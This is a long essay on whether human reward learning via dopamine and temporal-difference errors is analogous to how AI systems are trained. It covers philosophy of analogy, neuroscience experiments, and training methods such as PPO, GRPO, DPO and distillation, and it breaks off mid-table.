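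Norton (2020), in *Author's responses*, accepts that scientists often identify the fact of analogy last. He says his theory is about what makes an inference good and isn't meant to describe how scientists arrive at one. On his account, if a fact covers both systems, the inference is justified even if nobody has stated that fact, just as people can reason validly without naming a rule of logic. Without such a fact, the inference is a fallacy. Hydrogen's frequencies come from quantum jumps, which have nothing to do with tuning forks, so he accepts that the physicists' inference was unjustified.

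This reply is consistent, but it would not have helped anyone in 1871, when the physicist George Stoney was comparing molecules to violin strings and nobody knew about quantum jumps. Bartha's guidelines are meant to help people in that position judge whether an idea deserves investigation. The standard is low. At least one of the features that matter in the first system must be present in the second, and we must not know that any of them is absent. Bartha (2022), in *Prospects for Analogue Confirmation*, describes such guidelines as broadly compatible with Norton's position.

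Pope's comparison between human learning and AI training could meet Bartha's standard but not Norton's. It would then be a good reason to study how trained agents form values, but not to rely on a forecast of those values. The comparison may fail even Bartha's standard if Byrnes is right that human kindness depends on a reward function that responds to people's thoughts about one another. The usual reward functions in AI don't respond to such thoughts, so AI training would lack a critical feature of human learning.

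### Determination rules

A fact of analogy can be a simple generalisation, like the one about shadows, but Bartha points out that it can also be a determination rule, under which certain factors together fix an outcome. In an example he adapts from Davies and Russell, the value someone assigns to a used car depends only on its age, make, mileage, condition, colour and accident history. That person must then assign the same value to any two cars that are alike in all six respects.

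Davies and Russell write the general form as:

for all x and y, if F(x) = F(y), then G(x) = G(y)

*Determination, Uniformity, and Relevance* (Davies, 1988) describes Bob and Sue, who each own a 1982 Mustang of the same design, with the same engine and in the same good condition. Sue learns that her car is worth $3,500 as a trade-in, and Bob infers that his is worth about the same. He does not know how dealers calculate prices, but he knows which factors they take into account. If Sue's car is red, he cannot infer that his own is red, because those factors do not determine a car's colour.

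Bob's rule is weaker than a law that gives the price of every kind of car. With such a law, he could work out the price without asking Sue. Davies and Russell require the rule to be weaker in this way because they want an analogy to use information that only the known case can supply. They think people rely on determination rules all the time, often with exceptions. Their examples include the rules that nationality determines a person's language and that upbringing and education determine political leaning.

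The rule applies only if the two cars match on every factor. Cars that differ may still have the same value, since a newer car with a dent may be worth as much as an older one without. A small difference in one factor may also change the value a lot, as a single accident might, though a few extra miles hardly matter. To estimate the value of a car that does not match Sue's, Bob would have to know how each factor affects the price.

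### Four facts that might cover brains and AI

Each of the following facts could connect human learning with AI training:

1. Both systems learn from errors in predicted reward.
2. Both systems run TD learning.
3. A learner's learning rule, reward function, architecture, starting state and experience together fix its values.
4. Any learner of this kind comes to value the objects that preceded its rewards.

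If brains and AI systems both learn from errors in predicted reward, we can infer little more than that both learn nothing new from a reward they fully expect and lower their expectation when an expected reward fails to arrive. Even blocking, the failure of Kamin's rats to learn about the light, depends on calculating one error from all the cues together. A system that calculated a separate error for each cue would also learn from errors, but it would learn about the light.

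Shared TD learning would support more detailed predictions. In both systems, the error should move from the reward to the earliest cue that predicts it, and a cue that leads only to another cue should gain a value estimate for a while. But these predictions are only about value estimates. The learner in the earlier juice example fits them and still pursues nothing, because it has no policy.

A learning rule alone cannot determine what an agent pursues, even when the agent also has a policy. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, Byrnes considers AlphaZero, a program that learns to play board games. If it gets a reward of +1 for winning and −1 for losing, it becomes better and better at winning. If a developer swaps the two numbers, it becomes better and better at losing. In Reversi, the second version would end up superhuman at what Byrnes calls an entirely different game. Both versions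 have the same learning rule but different aims, and one such pair is enough to show that the rule doesn't settle the aim. People provide many more, since their brains presumably learn in much the same way but their values differ.

The determination rule is more believable if it adds the reward function, architecture, starting state and experience to the learning rule. Pope's own account is a shorter version that includes only the learning process, the reward function and experience. If the five-factor rule is true, an AI that matched a person in every factor would share that person's values. If the AI shared only the learning rule, we could not infer its values from the person's using the determination rule alone, just as Bob cannot work out the price of his car from Sue's if all he knows is that both are Mustangs. We would also need to know how differences in the other four factors change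 what a learner comes to value.

The inference from human learning to AI needs the last of the four facts, which would remove this difficulty. If any such learner comes to value the objects that preceded its rewards, the inference doesn't require an AI to have the same reward function or experience as a person. A developer could predict the AI's values from what preceded the rewards in its own training. People would then be a familiar example of a general claim, as the earth is in Galileo's argument, and someone who had established that claim by studying other learners would not need the human example.

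This claim is by far the boldest of the four, and as it stands, too vague to give definite predictions. Many things come before any reward. Just before the baby tasted the juice, it may have seen a pouch, a bright colour, its own hand and a parent's face. Norton describes a similar problem in Marie Curie's work on radium. Curie inferred from a tiny sample that all radium chloride forms crystals like those of barium chloride. She could also have described her sample as small, spiky or located in Paris, and a generalisation from almost any of these descriptions would have failed. She knew which description to use because crystallographers had spent more than a century learning which properties of crystals stay the same across samples.

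A theory of values similarly needs to specify which of the things that precede a reward a learner will come to value. Otherwise, it is consistent with both Pope and Turner's prediction that a person rewarded by a friend's smile will value the friendship and Byrnes's prediction that an AI rewarded by its supervisor's smile will value the smile.

### How broadly to describe what is shared

A reader of *We need a field of Reward Function Design* asked Byrnes why he and neuroscientists in general believe that the brain does reinforcement learning. He replied that the claim is controversial, and that much of the controversy seems to be about how broadly to define the term. The brain does not do reinforcement learning if the term covers only the algorithms that AI researchers now publish under that name. A broader definition would include anything with properties like Thorndike's law of effect,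 the principle that actions with pleasant results become more frequent. In support of the broader definition, Byrnes noted that psychologists used the term long before AI researchers did.

The broad definition makes it much safer to say that brains and AI have something in common, but less follows from saying it. The same is true of the first two candidate facts. Every system that runs TD learning also learns from errors in predicted reward, so the broader description is at least as likely to be true of the brain as the narrower one. But the narrower description implies everything the broader one does, and more. The law of effect is broader still. An AI that obeys it will tend to repeat actions that earned reward, whether it wants the reward, wants the things that came before the reward, or has no values at all.

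Norton found the same trade-off in principles philosophers have proposed to justify all reasoning from experience, such as the principle that nature is uniform. Nature is uniform in some respects but not in others, and a principle cannot specify which ones and still be universal.

Determination rules have this problem too. Adding factors makes a rule more likely to be true, but fewer pairs of cases then match. If Bob added the serial number to his list, the rule would certainly hold, but he could learn nothing from it about his own car because no other car would match. Similarly, a full enough description of a person's brain and life might well determine that person's values, but no AI would match that description.

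It is easy to argue for a shared mechanism using the broad definition of reinforcement learning and then draw a conclusion that needs the narrow one. For example, developers reward language models for good answers, and the models then give such answers more often. People also learn by reinforcement in this broad sense, but that doesn't show that a discovery about TD errors in monkeys applies to language models. "Reinforcement learner" might be a term like "bismuth", whose samples are alike in the ways that matter, or more like "wax", whose samples can differ in those ways.

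## Do dopamine neurons compute the temporal-difference error?

The claim that brains, like AI systems, run TD learning depends mostly on dopamine, a chemical that neurons release to change how other neurons respond and how strongly they connect. Many dopamine neurons lie in the midbrain and send fibres to the striatum, a region deep in the brain that helps select actions. If the activity of these neurons followed the error in the TD equation and changed what animals predict, it would be reasonable to say that the brain runs the algorithm.

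### The match with the equation

Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague made this case in *A neural substrate of prediction and reward* (1997), using recordings from single dopamine neurons in macaque monkeys. The neurons fired more when a reward arrived unexpectedly. Once a monkey had learned that a cue came before the reward, the neurons fired at the cue and no longer responded to the reward. If the reward then did not arrive, they fired less than usual. These responses match the errors in the juice example. According to Dudhabhate and Costa, 55 to 80% of the recorded neurons behaved this way, and other laboratories have since found the same pattern in other species and tasks.

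Recordings cannot show that the firing causes learning, so Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues used Kamin's blocking experiment to test this in 2013. They used optogenetics, which makes chosen neurons sensitive to light so that researchers can control them through an optical fibre. When they made rats' dopamine neurons fire as the expected reward arrived, the rats learned about the second cue despite the earlier training on the first. The burst of dopamine had the same effect as a surprise, and other groups found that briefly silencing dopamine neurons has the effect of a disappointing outcome.

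These experiments are strong evidence that dopamine can act as a prediction error, but they do not show that the error is specifically the TD error, because the Rescorla-Wagner rule also implies that an added error would let the second cue gain strength. The TD equation differs from that rule by comparing one moment's value estimate with the next.

### A circuit that subtracts

Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025), in *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, looked for this comparison in the wiring of the mouse brain. They studied the nucleus accumbens, the part of the striatum where dopamine most resembles the TD error. In place of a reward, they stimulated dopamine fibres there just after the mouse smelled an odour. With training, cells called D1 neurons responded more and more to the odour, as a value estimate would. The dopamine neurons also began to fire at the odour,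 and to dip when the stimulation did not come. Both changes in the dopamine neurons' activity were only about 5% of the size of the response to an unexpected drop of water.

The team then used seven patterns of light to drive the D1 neurons directly in untrained mice, including steady pulses, a rising ramp and a falling ramp. The D1 neurons followed each pattern, but dopamine jumped when D1 activity rose and dipped when that activity stopped, as expected if the circuit subtracts recent input from current input.

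During steady stimulation, dopamine settled below its baseline, as the TD equation predicts. If the value estimate stays at 1 and no reward arrives, the error is γ − 1, whereas a circuit that only measured change would give zero. Campbell and colleagues estimated γ at 0.53 per second, which gives an error of −0.47. An earlier study of mice waiting for rewards estimated γ at 0.56, but another study estimated it at about 0.9.

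This is the most specific evidence that the brain computes a TD error. It shows what the circuit does with its input, but not whether that input is a value estimate when an animal learns from real rewards. Another experiment suggests that it is. In mice trained with water, silencing the nucleus accumbens with a drug greatly increased the dopamine neurons' response to expected water, but not to unexpected water.

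Mesa (2026) collected other researchers' reactions in *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit*. Kauê Costa noted that the team had measured facial movements and had not shown that the stimulation changes an animal's choices. Nathaniel Daw said it was still unclear how the brain determines a reward's worth. Naoshige Uchida, whose laboratory did the work, does not claim that all reward learning depends on TD learning, or even on dopamine.

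### Many predictions at once

The simplest TD learner keeps one value estimate for each situation, which settles at the average. Will Dabney of DeepMind and colleagues proposed in 2020 that dopamine neurons keep many estimates. They reanalysed recordings from mice that received water drops of different sizes. The neurons switched from firing less than usual to firing more at different drop sizes, so a middling drop raised firing in some neurons and lowered it in others. If every neuron calculated the same error, all of them would have switched at the same size.

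Such differences arise if neurons give positive and negative errors different weights. Suppose a cue leads to a reward of 1 half the time and to nothing otherwise. An estimate that weights both kinds of error equally settles at 0.5. If positive errors count three times as much, it settles at 0.75, where the upward steps (3 × 0.25) balance the downward ones (0.75). If negative errors count three times as much, it settles at 0.25. Together, these estimates can distinguish the gamble from a certain reward of 0.5, for which all three would be 0.5. AI researchers call this method distributional reinforcement learning. They found that it improved their programs' performance before anyone looked for it in the brain.

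Three papers in *Nature* extended this idea in 2025. In *An opponent striatal circuit for distributional reinforcement learning*, Lowet, Zheng and colleagues found that neurons in the mouse striatum encode how much a reward varies as well as its average. Paul Masset and colleagues reported that dopamine neurons discount the future at different rates. Margarida Sousa and colleagues combined the two ideas. The Neuroscience News article *Dopamine Neurons Map Future Rewards, Not Just Past Ones* describes a population in which some neurons specialise in immediate rewards and others in delayed ones, and some are optimistic and others cautious.

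A range of discount rates lets an animal separate the size of a reward from its delay. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 1 one step away and a reward of 1.11 two steps away both have a value estimate of 0.9. With γ at 0.5, the estimates are 0.5 and 0.28.

Some dopamine neurons also respond when one reward replaces another that the animal likes equally well, although an error in total value would then be zero. In *Dopaminergic prediction errors in the ventral tegmental area reflect a multithreaded predictive model*, Takahashi, Stalnaker and colleagues (2023) modified the TD model to make several predictions in parallel, so that an animal can correctly predict how good a reward will be and still be wrong about which reward it will get. All these proposals keep the TD error but use several errors instead of one.

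### Ramps, movements and neutral cues

Other findings are harder to explain as temporal-difference errors. In 2013 researchers found that dopamine in the nucleus accumbens rose steadily as animals approached a reward they fully expected. A fully expected reward should produce no error during the approach. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the correct value estimates for the last three steps are 0.81, 0.9 and 1, and the error between each step and the next is zero.

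A ramp could still be a TD error if the estimates rose more steeply than this. Estimates of 0.5, 0.7 and 1 would give errors of 0.13 and then 0.2. But TD learning should correct such estimates, so this explanation needs something that keeps them wrong. Floeder, Jeong and colleagues (2025) list several candidates in *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales*, including memory lapses and uncertainty that the animal resolves as it gets closer to the reward. They also mention the rival view that a ramp motivates the animal by signaling how good its present situation is, rather than signaling an error.

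Floeder and colleagues also found that dopamine ramps depend on the time between trials. Mice heard an eight-second tone and got sucrose one second after it ended. Dopamine ramped only if the tone's pitch changed steadily, which let the mice tell how close the sucrose was, and only if the gaps between trials were short (8 seconds on average, rather than 55). The ramps appeared on the first day of short gaps and disappeared on the first day of long ones. Any explanation of ramps therefore has to account for the effect of these gaps.

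Dopamine neurons also differ from one another. Even in 1997, a sizeable minority did not fit the equation. Dudhabhate and Costa report that neurons serving different regions differ in their genetic profiles and activity, and that much of this activity looks nothing like a reward prediction error.

*Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* (Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara et al., 2025) gives the clearest example of a dopamine signal that is not a reward prediction error. Mice heard a burst of tones and went to one port if the tones were mostly low and another if they were mostly high. In the front of the striatum, dopamine followed reward prediction errors. In the tail, at the back, it rose when a mouse moved towards the side opposite the recorded half of the brain, and it did not respond when a reward was larger or smaller than usual.

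This signal was a different kind of error, which Greenstreet and colleagues call an action prediction error. It is the difference between what the animal does and what it was expected to do in that situation. The signal shrank as the mice learned which movement went with which sound, and grew again when a familiar movement followed an unfamiliar noise. When the researchers stimulated dopamine in the tail of the striatum as a mouse made its choice, the mouse became more likely to make the same choice after that sound. In their model, this system cannot find rewarding actions by itself. Reward errors first lead the animal to a good action, and action errors then make it a habit simply because the animal keeps repeating it.

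Dopamine may also carry errors in predictions about things that are neither rewards nor actions. In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) recorded dopamine release in rats learning that one neutral cue came before another, with no reward involved, and found that it followed the errors in those predictions too. In *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* (2020), researchers activated dopamine neurons while rats learned about sequences of events. If dopamine were simply a TD error, the earlier cues should have gained higher value estimates, but they did not. The rats instead learned which event followed which cue. This result also complicates the interpretation of the unblocking experiment, since a rat that learns what a cue leads to will respond to the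 cue even if the cue's value estimate has not changed directly.

### Looking back from the reward

The most developed alternative to TD learning is adjusted net contingency for causal relations (ANCCR), which Huijeong Jeong, Vijay Namboodiri and colleagues proposed in 2022. A TD learner predicts what will follow a cue, whereas in ANCCR an animal that receives a reward looks back for what came before it.

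The two directions can give very different answers. Suppose a tone sounds 100 times an hour and sucrose arrives 10 times an hour, always just after a tone. Looking forward, the chance of sucrose after a tone is only 10%. Looking back, the chance that a tone came before the sucrose is 100%. An animal still needs the forward prediction to decide what to do, and ANCCR gets it from Bayes' rule:

P(reward after cue) = P(cue before reward) × P(reward) / P(cue)

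Here the result is 1 × 10/100, or 10%. In this model, dopamine marks events whose causes are worth learning, and so controls how much the animal updates its backward-looking association. Once the animal learns that a cue causes reward, the cue's own causes become worth learning too, so dopamine neurons start responding to the cue.

ANCCR has the unusual implication that an animal should learn ten times as much from each reward if rewards are ten times rarer. The animal updates the backward-looking term only when a reward arrives, but it updates the overall rates of rewards and cues all the time. It can sensibly combine them using Bayes' rule only if both cover the same stretch of the past. To cover the last hour, an animal that gets 60 rewards an hour should give each one a weight of about 1/60, while an animal that gets 6 should give each one about 1/6.

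### Learning speed and the time between rewards

Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, tested this in thirsty mice. A quarter-second tone came shortly before a drop of sucrose, and the researchers counted a mouse as having learned when it began to lick in response to the tone. One group had 50 trials a day with 60 seconds between them, and another had 6 a day with 600 seconds between them. In the standard TD model, the modeller chooses the learning rate α, and it does not depend on the time between rewards.

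The mice with 600-second gaps learned in 8.8 trials on average, and those with 60-second gaps needed 94. Removing nine of every ten trials did not change the total time the mice took to learn. Other groups had gaps of 30, 300 and 3,600 seconds.

| Gap between trials | Trials needed to learn | Trials × gap |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 176 | 88 minutes |
| 60 seconds | 94 | 94 minutes |
| 300 seconds | 16.7 | 84 minutes |
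| 600 seconds | 8.8 | 88 minutes |
| 3,600 seconds | 3.6 | 216 minutes |

The relationship is almost exactly proportional for gaps of 30 to 600 seconds. It does not hold for gaps of an hour, where it predicted learning within 1.3 trials. The dopamine response to the tone followed the same pattern, appearing after 3.6 trials with 600-second gaps and 36 trials with 60-second gaps. The rule also held for mice learning to fear a tone that came before a shock. Tripling the gap cut the number of trials they needed to a third.

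Burke and colleagues ruled out several simpler explanations. Mice with 60-second gaps learned no faster per trial when they had six trials a day instead of fifty, so having fewer rewards to get used to each day does not explain the fast learning. Keeping the six-trial mice in the apparatus for another 55 minutes after their trials did not speed learning either. Playing other tones during the 600-second gaps did not slow learning. Free chocolate milk during those gaps slowed it only a little, to 12 trials, so the time between sucrose rewards seems to matter much more than the time between rewards of any kind.

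To separate the effect of the time between rewards from that of the time between tones, they then played tones 60 seconds apart but gave sucrose after only half of them, which doubled the time between rewards. The mice needed 45 rewards to learn, close to the roughly 44 expected if the spacing of the rewards set the speed of learning, and far fewer than the roughly 91 expected if the spacing of the tones did.

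A TD model that could learn values for the gaps themselves fitted these results much worse than ANCCR did. Burke and colleagues also tried a TD model whose learning rate rose with the time between rewards. This removed most of the difference in fit, though the statistical evidence still favoured ANCCR by roughly fifteen to one. They object that nothing in TD learning explains why the rate should change in this way. The objection is fair, but it concerns how much an animal learns from each error, and that error could still be the TD error.

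Another of their findings concerns the error itself. In the juice example, the estimate for the delay rises before the estimate for the cue. If the experimenter withheld the juice on the second trial, the error would be −0.5, even though the cue does not yet produce a response. On the TD account, dopamine should therefore start to dip at missing rewards no later than it starts to rise at the cue. In the mice that got sucrose after half the tones, the response to the tone appeared after 25 unrewarded trials and the dip only after 107. An early dip might be too small to detect, but the response to the tone had reached 95% of its final size before the dip reached half of its final size. ANCCR predicts a late dip, because a missing reward counts as an event in the model only once the animal has learned the association well. The evidence comes from six mice, and Burke and colleagues accept that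 a TD model could also explain it if animals first learned that a reward comes and only later learned when.

### Models that learn timing

Models of this kind already exist. Cone, Clopath and Shouval (2024), in *Learning to express reward prediction error-like dopaminergic activity requires plastic representations of time*, point out that most biological versions of TD learning track the time between each cue and its reward with a separate chain of neurons that fire one after another. An animal does not know in advance which cues will matter, so it would need a chain for every cue it might see or hear, each long enough for any delay. Experimenters have found such sequences in the brain, but generally after learning, and the sequences stretch or rearrange when the delay changes.

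Cone and colleagues propose a model called FLEX, in which the brain learns the timing along with the association. Dopamine in FLEX resembles a reward prediction error but is not identical to one. They also cite conflicting evidence: some laboratories have seen the dopamine response shift gradually backwards from reward to cue, as it does in the juice example, and others have not. A version of TD learning that keeps a memory trace of recent events can learn without this gradual shift, so the shift's absence does not refute TD learning in general.

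### The dispute over uncued rewards

In *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025) designed an experiment for which TD learning and ANCCR make different predictions. Mice learned that odour A led to water 75% of the time and that odour B led to nothing. Odour A came on 40% of trials and odour B on 20%, and on the other 40% nothing happened. The researchers then added water to 75% of these empty trials. For one group the extra water came without warning, and for another a new odour, C, came before it.

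Both groups got the same number of rewards, half of them after odour A, so working backwards from the water to the odour gives the same result for both. Yet the mice that got unannounced water licked less in response to odour A, and their dopamine response to it fell sharply. In the other group, licking did not change and the dopamine response fell much less. Qian and colleagues ran ANCCR with 21,000 combinations of settings, and none reproduced this pattern.

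TD learning can explain the difference if the mouse has a value estimate for the time between trials. When water can arrive without warning, the estimate just before odour A is higher, so the odour raises it by less. When odour C comes before the extra water, the estimate is lower because the mouse knows it will have to smell an odour and wait before any water arrives.

This explanation depends heavily on how the model represents the gap. A TD model with no representation of the gap predicted no change in either group, and one that timed the gap perfectly predicted a fall in both. The model that fit best assumed that the mouse grows steadily more confident that the next trial is about to start. Qian and colleagues chose that representation by hand, but a small artificial network trained on TD errors developed a similar one without being given it. *What dopamine teaches depends on what the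 brain believes* (2025), a commentary on the study, interpreted it as reaffirming TD learning against its recent challengers.

In *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues, 2026), the ANCCR group replied that the mice partly treated odours A and C as the same. Each reward after odour C would then help maintain a general association between odours and water, and unannounced water would weaken it. They point out that Qian's mice learned about odour C unusually fast, as they would if they were generalising from odour A.

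Jeong and colleagues also ran a new test, which relied on animals quickly recovering a response that has died out. Mice learned that two tones, A and B, each led to sucrose half the time. One group then heard tone A without sucrose until they stopped licking. When the sucrose returned, they started licking at tone A again within a few trials, so they had not forgotten the association. A second group also heard tone A without sucrose, but between those trials tone B still led to sucrose. These mice took as long to relearn tone A as they had to learn it the first time, and 40% never relearned it.

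ANCCR explains the difference because, in that model, only a reward that arrives without tone A can weaken the memory that tone A comes before rewards. Silencing the dopamine neurons when sucrose followed tone B protected that memory, and the mice relearned tone A quickly. In a third group, rewarded trials with tone B slowed relearning even though they began only after the sessions with tone A had ended. That result is hard to reconcile with theories in which the mouse stores away the old association when the sucrose first stops. The kind of network that had explained Qian's results failed to explain why the first two groups differed.

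Each model thus needs an added assumption to explain the other side's best experiment. Qian's TD model needs the right representation of the time between trials, and ANCCR needs generalisation between cues. Both assumptions are plausible, and animals do generalise. But they make it harder for any single experiment to settle the dispute. Neither group has yet shown that one model fits both sets of results under the same assumptions.

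### What the surviving accounts share

In all these accounts, the dopamine response to an event depends at least partly on what the animal already expects, and it affects what the animal learns. This includes ANCCR, which gives a cue less credit for a reward when something else already explains the reward. Namboodiri told Mesa that ANCCR also involves calculating the difference in value between the present state and the previous one, and that Campbell's circuit does not rule out ANCCR.

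TD learning also requires the prediction to be about reward, but dopamine in Greenstreet's mice followed errors about movements, and in Costa's rats it followed errors about neutral cues. The animal must learn forwards, from each moment to the next, but according to ANCCR it doesn't. Dopamine must also signal the direction and size of the correction to an estimate. In ANCCR and some other recent models, dopamine instead sets how much an animal learns, while other signals determine what it learns.

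The shared core is therefore the broad claim that the brain learns when events differ from its predictions. This includes more than TD learning, and more than learning from errors in predicted reward. Learning from reward errors does describe the nucleus accumbens well, and the TD equation is a good approximation there. It has survived many tests, with disputed exceptions over timing and the speed of learning. An argument about AI can draw on nearly all of this evidence if it needs only the broad claim, but only on evidence from part of the dopamine system if it needs the TD equation itself.

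## Are today's AI systems trained by temporal-difference errors?

Neuroscientists have to infer the brain's learning rule from experiments, but developers write an AI system's learning rule. Anyone who can read the training code or a detailed technical report can therefore check whether the rule contains a reward prediction error, and whether that error is a TD error, which compares one value estimate with the next. Most published rules for training language models on reward contain a reward prediction error, but it is often not a TD error.

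### Programs that play games

Some of the best-known early AI programs learned from TD errors. In the early 1990s Gerald Tesauro of IBM built TD-Gammon, which learned backgammon by playing against itself. After each move it compared its estimated chance of winning with its estimate one move earlier, and adjusted its network to reduce the difference. The process was the same as in the juice example, but with many more steps before an actual result entered the calculation at the end of the game.

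In 2015 the AI company DeepMind published the deep Q-network, which learned to play dozens of Atari video games from the screen and the score. It had no separate policy. It estimated the future reward for each available action, a number called Q, and usually took the action with the highest estimate. Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, give the error in this method as:

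δ = r + γ × (highest Q in the next situation) − Q(action taken)

Suppose an action scores 1 point, the best action in the next situation has an estimate of 10, and γ is 0.9. If the estimate for the first action was 8, the error is 1 + (0.9 × 10) − 8 = 2, so that estimate rises.

DeepMind's AlphaZero also estimates the value of positions, but it moves those estimates towards the final result of each game rather than towards later estimates. A win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, so if it valued a position at 0.2 and went on to win, the error is 0.8, whatever it estimated for the positions in between. This is a reward prediction error but not a TD error. Before each move, AlphaZero also searches through possible continuations, and training makes its policy more likely to choose the moves that ranked highest in the search. The policy therefore learns from neither kind of error.

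### Pretraining

Language models start with pretraining, which involves no reward. The model reads text one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and gives a probability to every token that could come next. Suppose that after "The cat sat on the" it gives "mat" a probability of 0.6 and "floor" 0.1, and the text continues with "mat". The error for "mat" is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, and the error for "floor" is 0 − 0.1 = −0.1. Training raises or lowers the model's score for each token in proportion to that token's error.

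Pretraining uses a prediction error, and the model learns little from a token it already expected. But the error does not measure reward. "Mat" counts as correct only because it came next in the text, and a lie or an insult would count as correct for the same reason. The closest parallel in the dopamine research is Costa's rats, whose dopamine tracked errors in predicting neutral cues. The pretraining error is also not a TD error, because it compares a prediction with the actual next token rather than with a later prediction.

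### PPO and its critic

After pretraining, developers usually apply reinforcement learning. The model writes an answer, which a test, a person or a reward model scores, and training then makes similar answers more or less likely. The language model is the policy, and each token is an action. An answer may contain thousands of tokens but get a single score, which does not show which tokens helped.

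Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which OpenAI published in 2017, uses a critic to work this out. *GAGPO* (2026) describes it as the classical method for training language models on human feedback. The critic is usually a second large network. It reads the unfinished answer and predicts the final score, so the training program can compute a TD error at every token. As Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, set out, PPO then adds up the errors from that token onwards:

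A = δ₁ + (γλ)δ₂ + (γλ)²δ₃ + …

A is the token's advantage, or how much better things went than the critic predicted. A positive advantage makes the token more likely, though PPO limits how much one update can change its probability. The number λ (lambda), from 0 to 1, controls how much the later errors count and is unrelated to the λ in the Rescorla-Wagner rule.

Suppose a model solves a problem in three steps. The first step is good, the second contains a slip, and the third repairs it. The final answer is correct and earns a reward of 1. With γ at 1, the errors and advantages might be:

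| Step | Critic's estimate before the step | TD error | Advantage if λ = 0 | Advantage if λ = 0.5 | Advantage if λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Good start | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 2. Slip | 0.8 | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.1 | 0.2 |
| 3. Repair | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Whether PPO trains a policy on TD errors depends on the setting λ. If λ is 0, each advantage is the TD error, and training makes the slip less likely. If λ is 1, the slip's advantage is −0.4 + 0.6 = 0.2, so training makes it more likely. The critic's later estimates cancel out, leaving the final reward minus the estimate before the step, which is 1 − 0.8. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) show more generally in *To Critic Or Not To Critic* that the advantage no longer relies on the critic's later predictions when λ is 1. PPO with this setting uses the same kind of error that trains AlphaZero's value estimates.

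Developers set λ differently. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) runs PPO with λ at 1, following the earlier Open-Reasoner-Zero project. Hou and colleagues instead bring λ closer to 1 as answers get longer. For a 1,000-token answer, their formula gives 1 − 1/(1.5 × 1,000), or about 0.9993. Even this small difference from 1 adds up over a long answer. Wei and colleagues calculate that at the first token of a long answer, the actual result gets only about half the weight, and the critic's later estimates get the rest.

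The critic also has to learn. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) describes critics that learn from a mixture of later estimates and actual rewards, which is a form of TD learning. Hou and colleagues train their critic only on final scores, so their system uses TD errors to change the policy but not to correct value estimates, which was the original purpose of TD errors.

### GRPO and the group average

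Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, has no critic. Wei and colleagues report that open-source developers largely abandoned critics after DeepSeek used GRPO to train its reasoning model R1. A critic uses a lot of memory, complicates the code and may predict badly.

In GRPO, the model answers the same question several times, and the training program compares the scores. The advantage of an answer with score r is:

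A = (r − mean score of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose four answers score 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean is 0.5, and every score is 0.5 away from it, so the standard deviation is also 0.5. Every token in a correct answer gets (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = +1, and every token in a wrong answer gets (0 − 0.5)/0.5 = −1.

If only one of the four answers is correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58, so a rare success has a larger effect than a common one. If all four are correct, every score equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) adds a small constant to the standard deviation, which avoids dividing zero by zero in this case.

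The group mean serves as the expected reward, so GRPO uses a reward prediction error in a broad sense. Like the monkey that has learned to expect juice, the model learns nothing from a reward it always gets. But no part of the model predicts the reward. The training program calculates the mean after the answers are complete, uses it for that update and discards it.

GRPO's error is not a TD error, because it does not compare one moment in an answer with the next. In this respect GRPO is more like the Rescorla-Wagner rule, which treats a whole trial as a single event. If the three-step solution above were one of the two correct answers in the group, its good start, slip and repair would each get +1. A wrong answer might begin with the same good start, which would get −1. GRPO can still discourage slips over many answers, because answers with slips are more often wrong. A critic can identify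 the slip within a single answer if its estimates are good.

Wei and colleagues compared PPO and GRPO in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. A critic's predictions make PPO's updates less noisy, but if the predictions are wrong, using more answers in each update will not correct them. GRPO avoids this bias but is noisier, and using more answers reduces the noise. When the team trained a small language model on mathematics, GRPO overtook the version of PPO that relied most on its critic once each update used about 1,000 answers. It matched the version that relied least on its critic at 256 answers per update. In the longest version of a simulated running task, two of the three versions of PPO were still ahead of GRPO at about 65,000 attempts per update. The choice between a TD error and a group average therefore depends partly on how many answers developers can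 generate for each update, and they can change it from one model to the next.

### Training without a reward prediction error

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which researchers at Stanford introduced in 2023, trains a model without a critic or a group average. It starts with pairs of answers in which people have marked the one they prefer. Training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other, compared with a fixed copy of the model. The update is larger when the model does not yet favour the preferred answer. If the model's probabilities imply a 50% chance that a person would choose that answer, the update has a weight of 0.5, and if they imply a 90% chance, the weight is 0.1. This weight is an error in predicting a person's choice, not a reward prediction error, because DPO gives the model no reward during training.

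On-policy distillation is another method without reward. A student model writes an answer, and a teacher model calculates how likely it would have been to write each token. In *GLM-5* (2026), a technical report on a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, the advantage of each token is:

A = log(teacher's probability / student's probability)

If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the student gives it 0.3, the advantage is log 2, or about 0.69, so training makes the student more likely to write that token. Like a TD error, the advantage can differ at every token, but it compares two policies at the same moment, while a TD error compares two value estimates at successive moments.

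A distilled model's teachers may themselves have learned from reward. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes how DeepSeek trained separate specialists with GRPO in areas such as mathematics and coding, then used distillation to combine more than ten teachers into a single model. Distillation replaced the mixed reinforcement learning stage used for the previous version. The final model therefore learned by copying teachers that reward prediction errors had helped to shape.

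### What leading developers use

Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, often publish their training rules.

| Model | Published training rule after pretraining | TD error? |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | Reinforcement learning with the mean reward as the expected reward | No |
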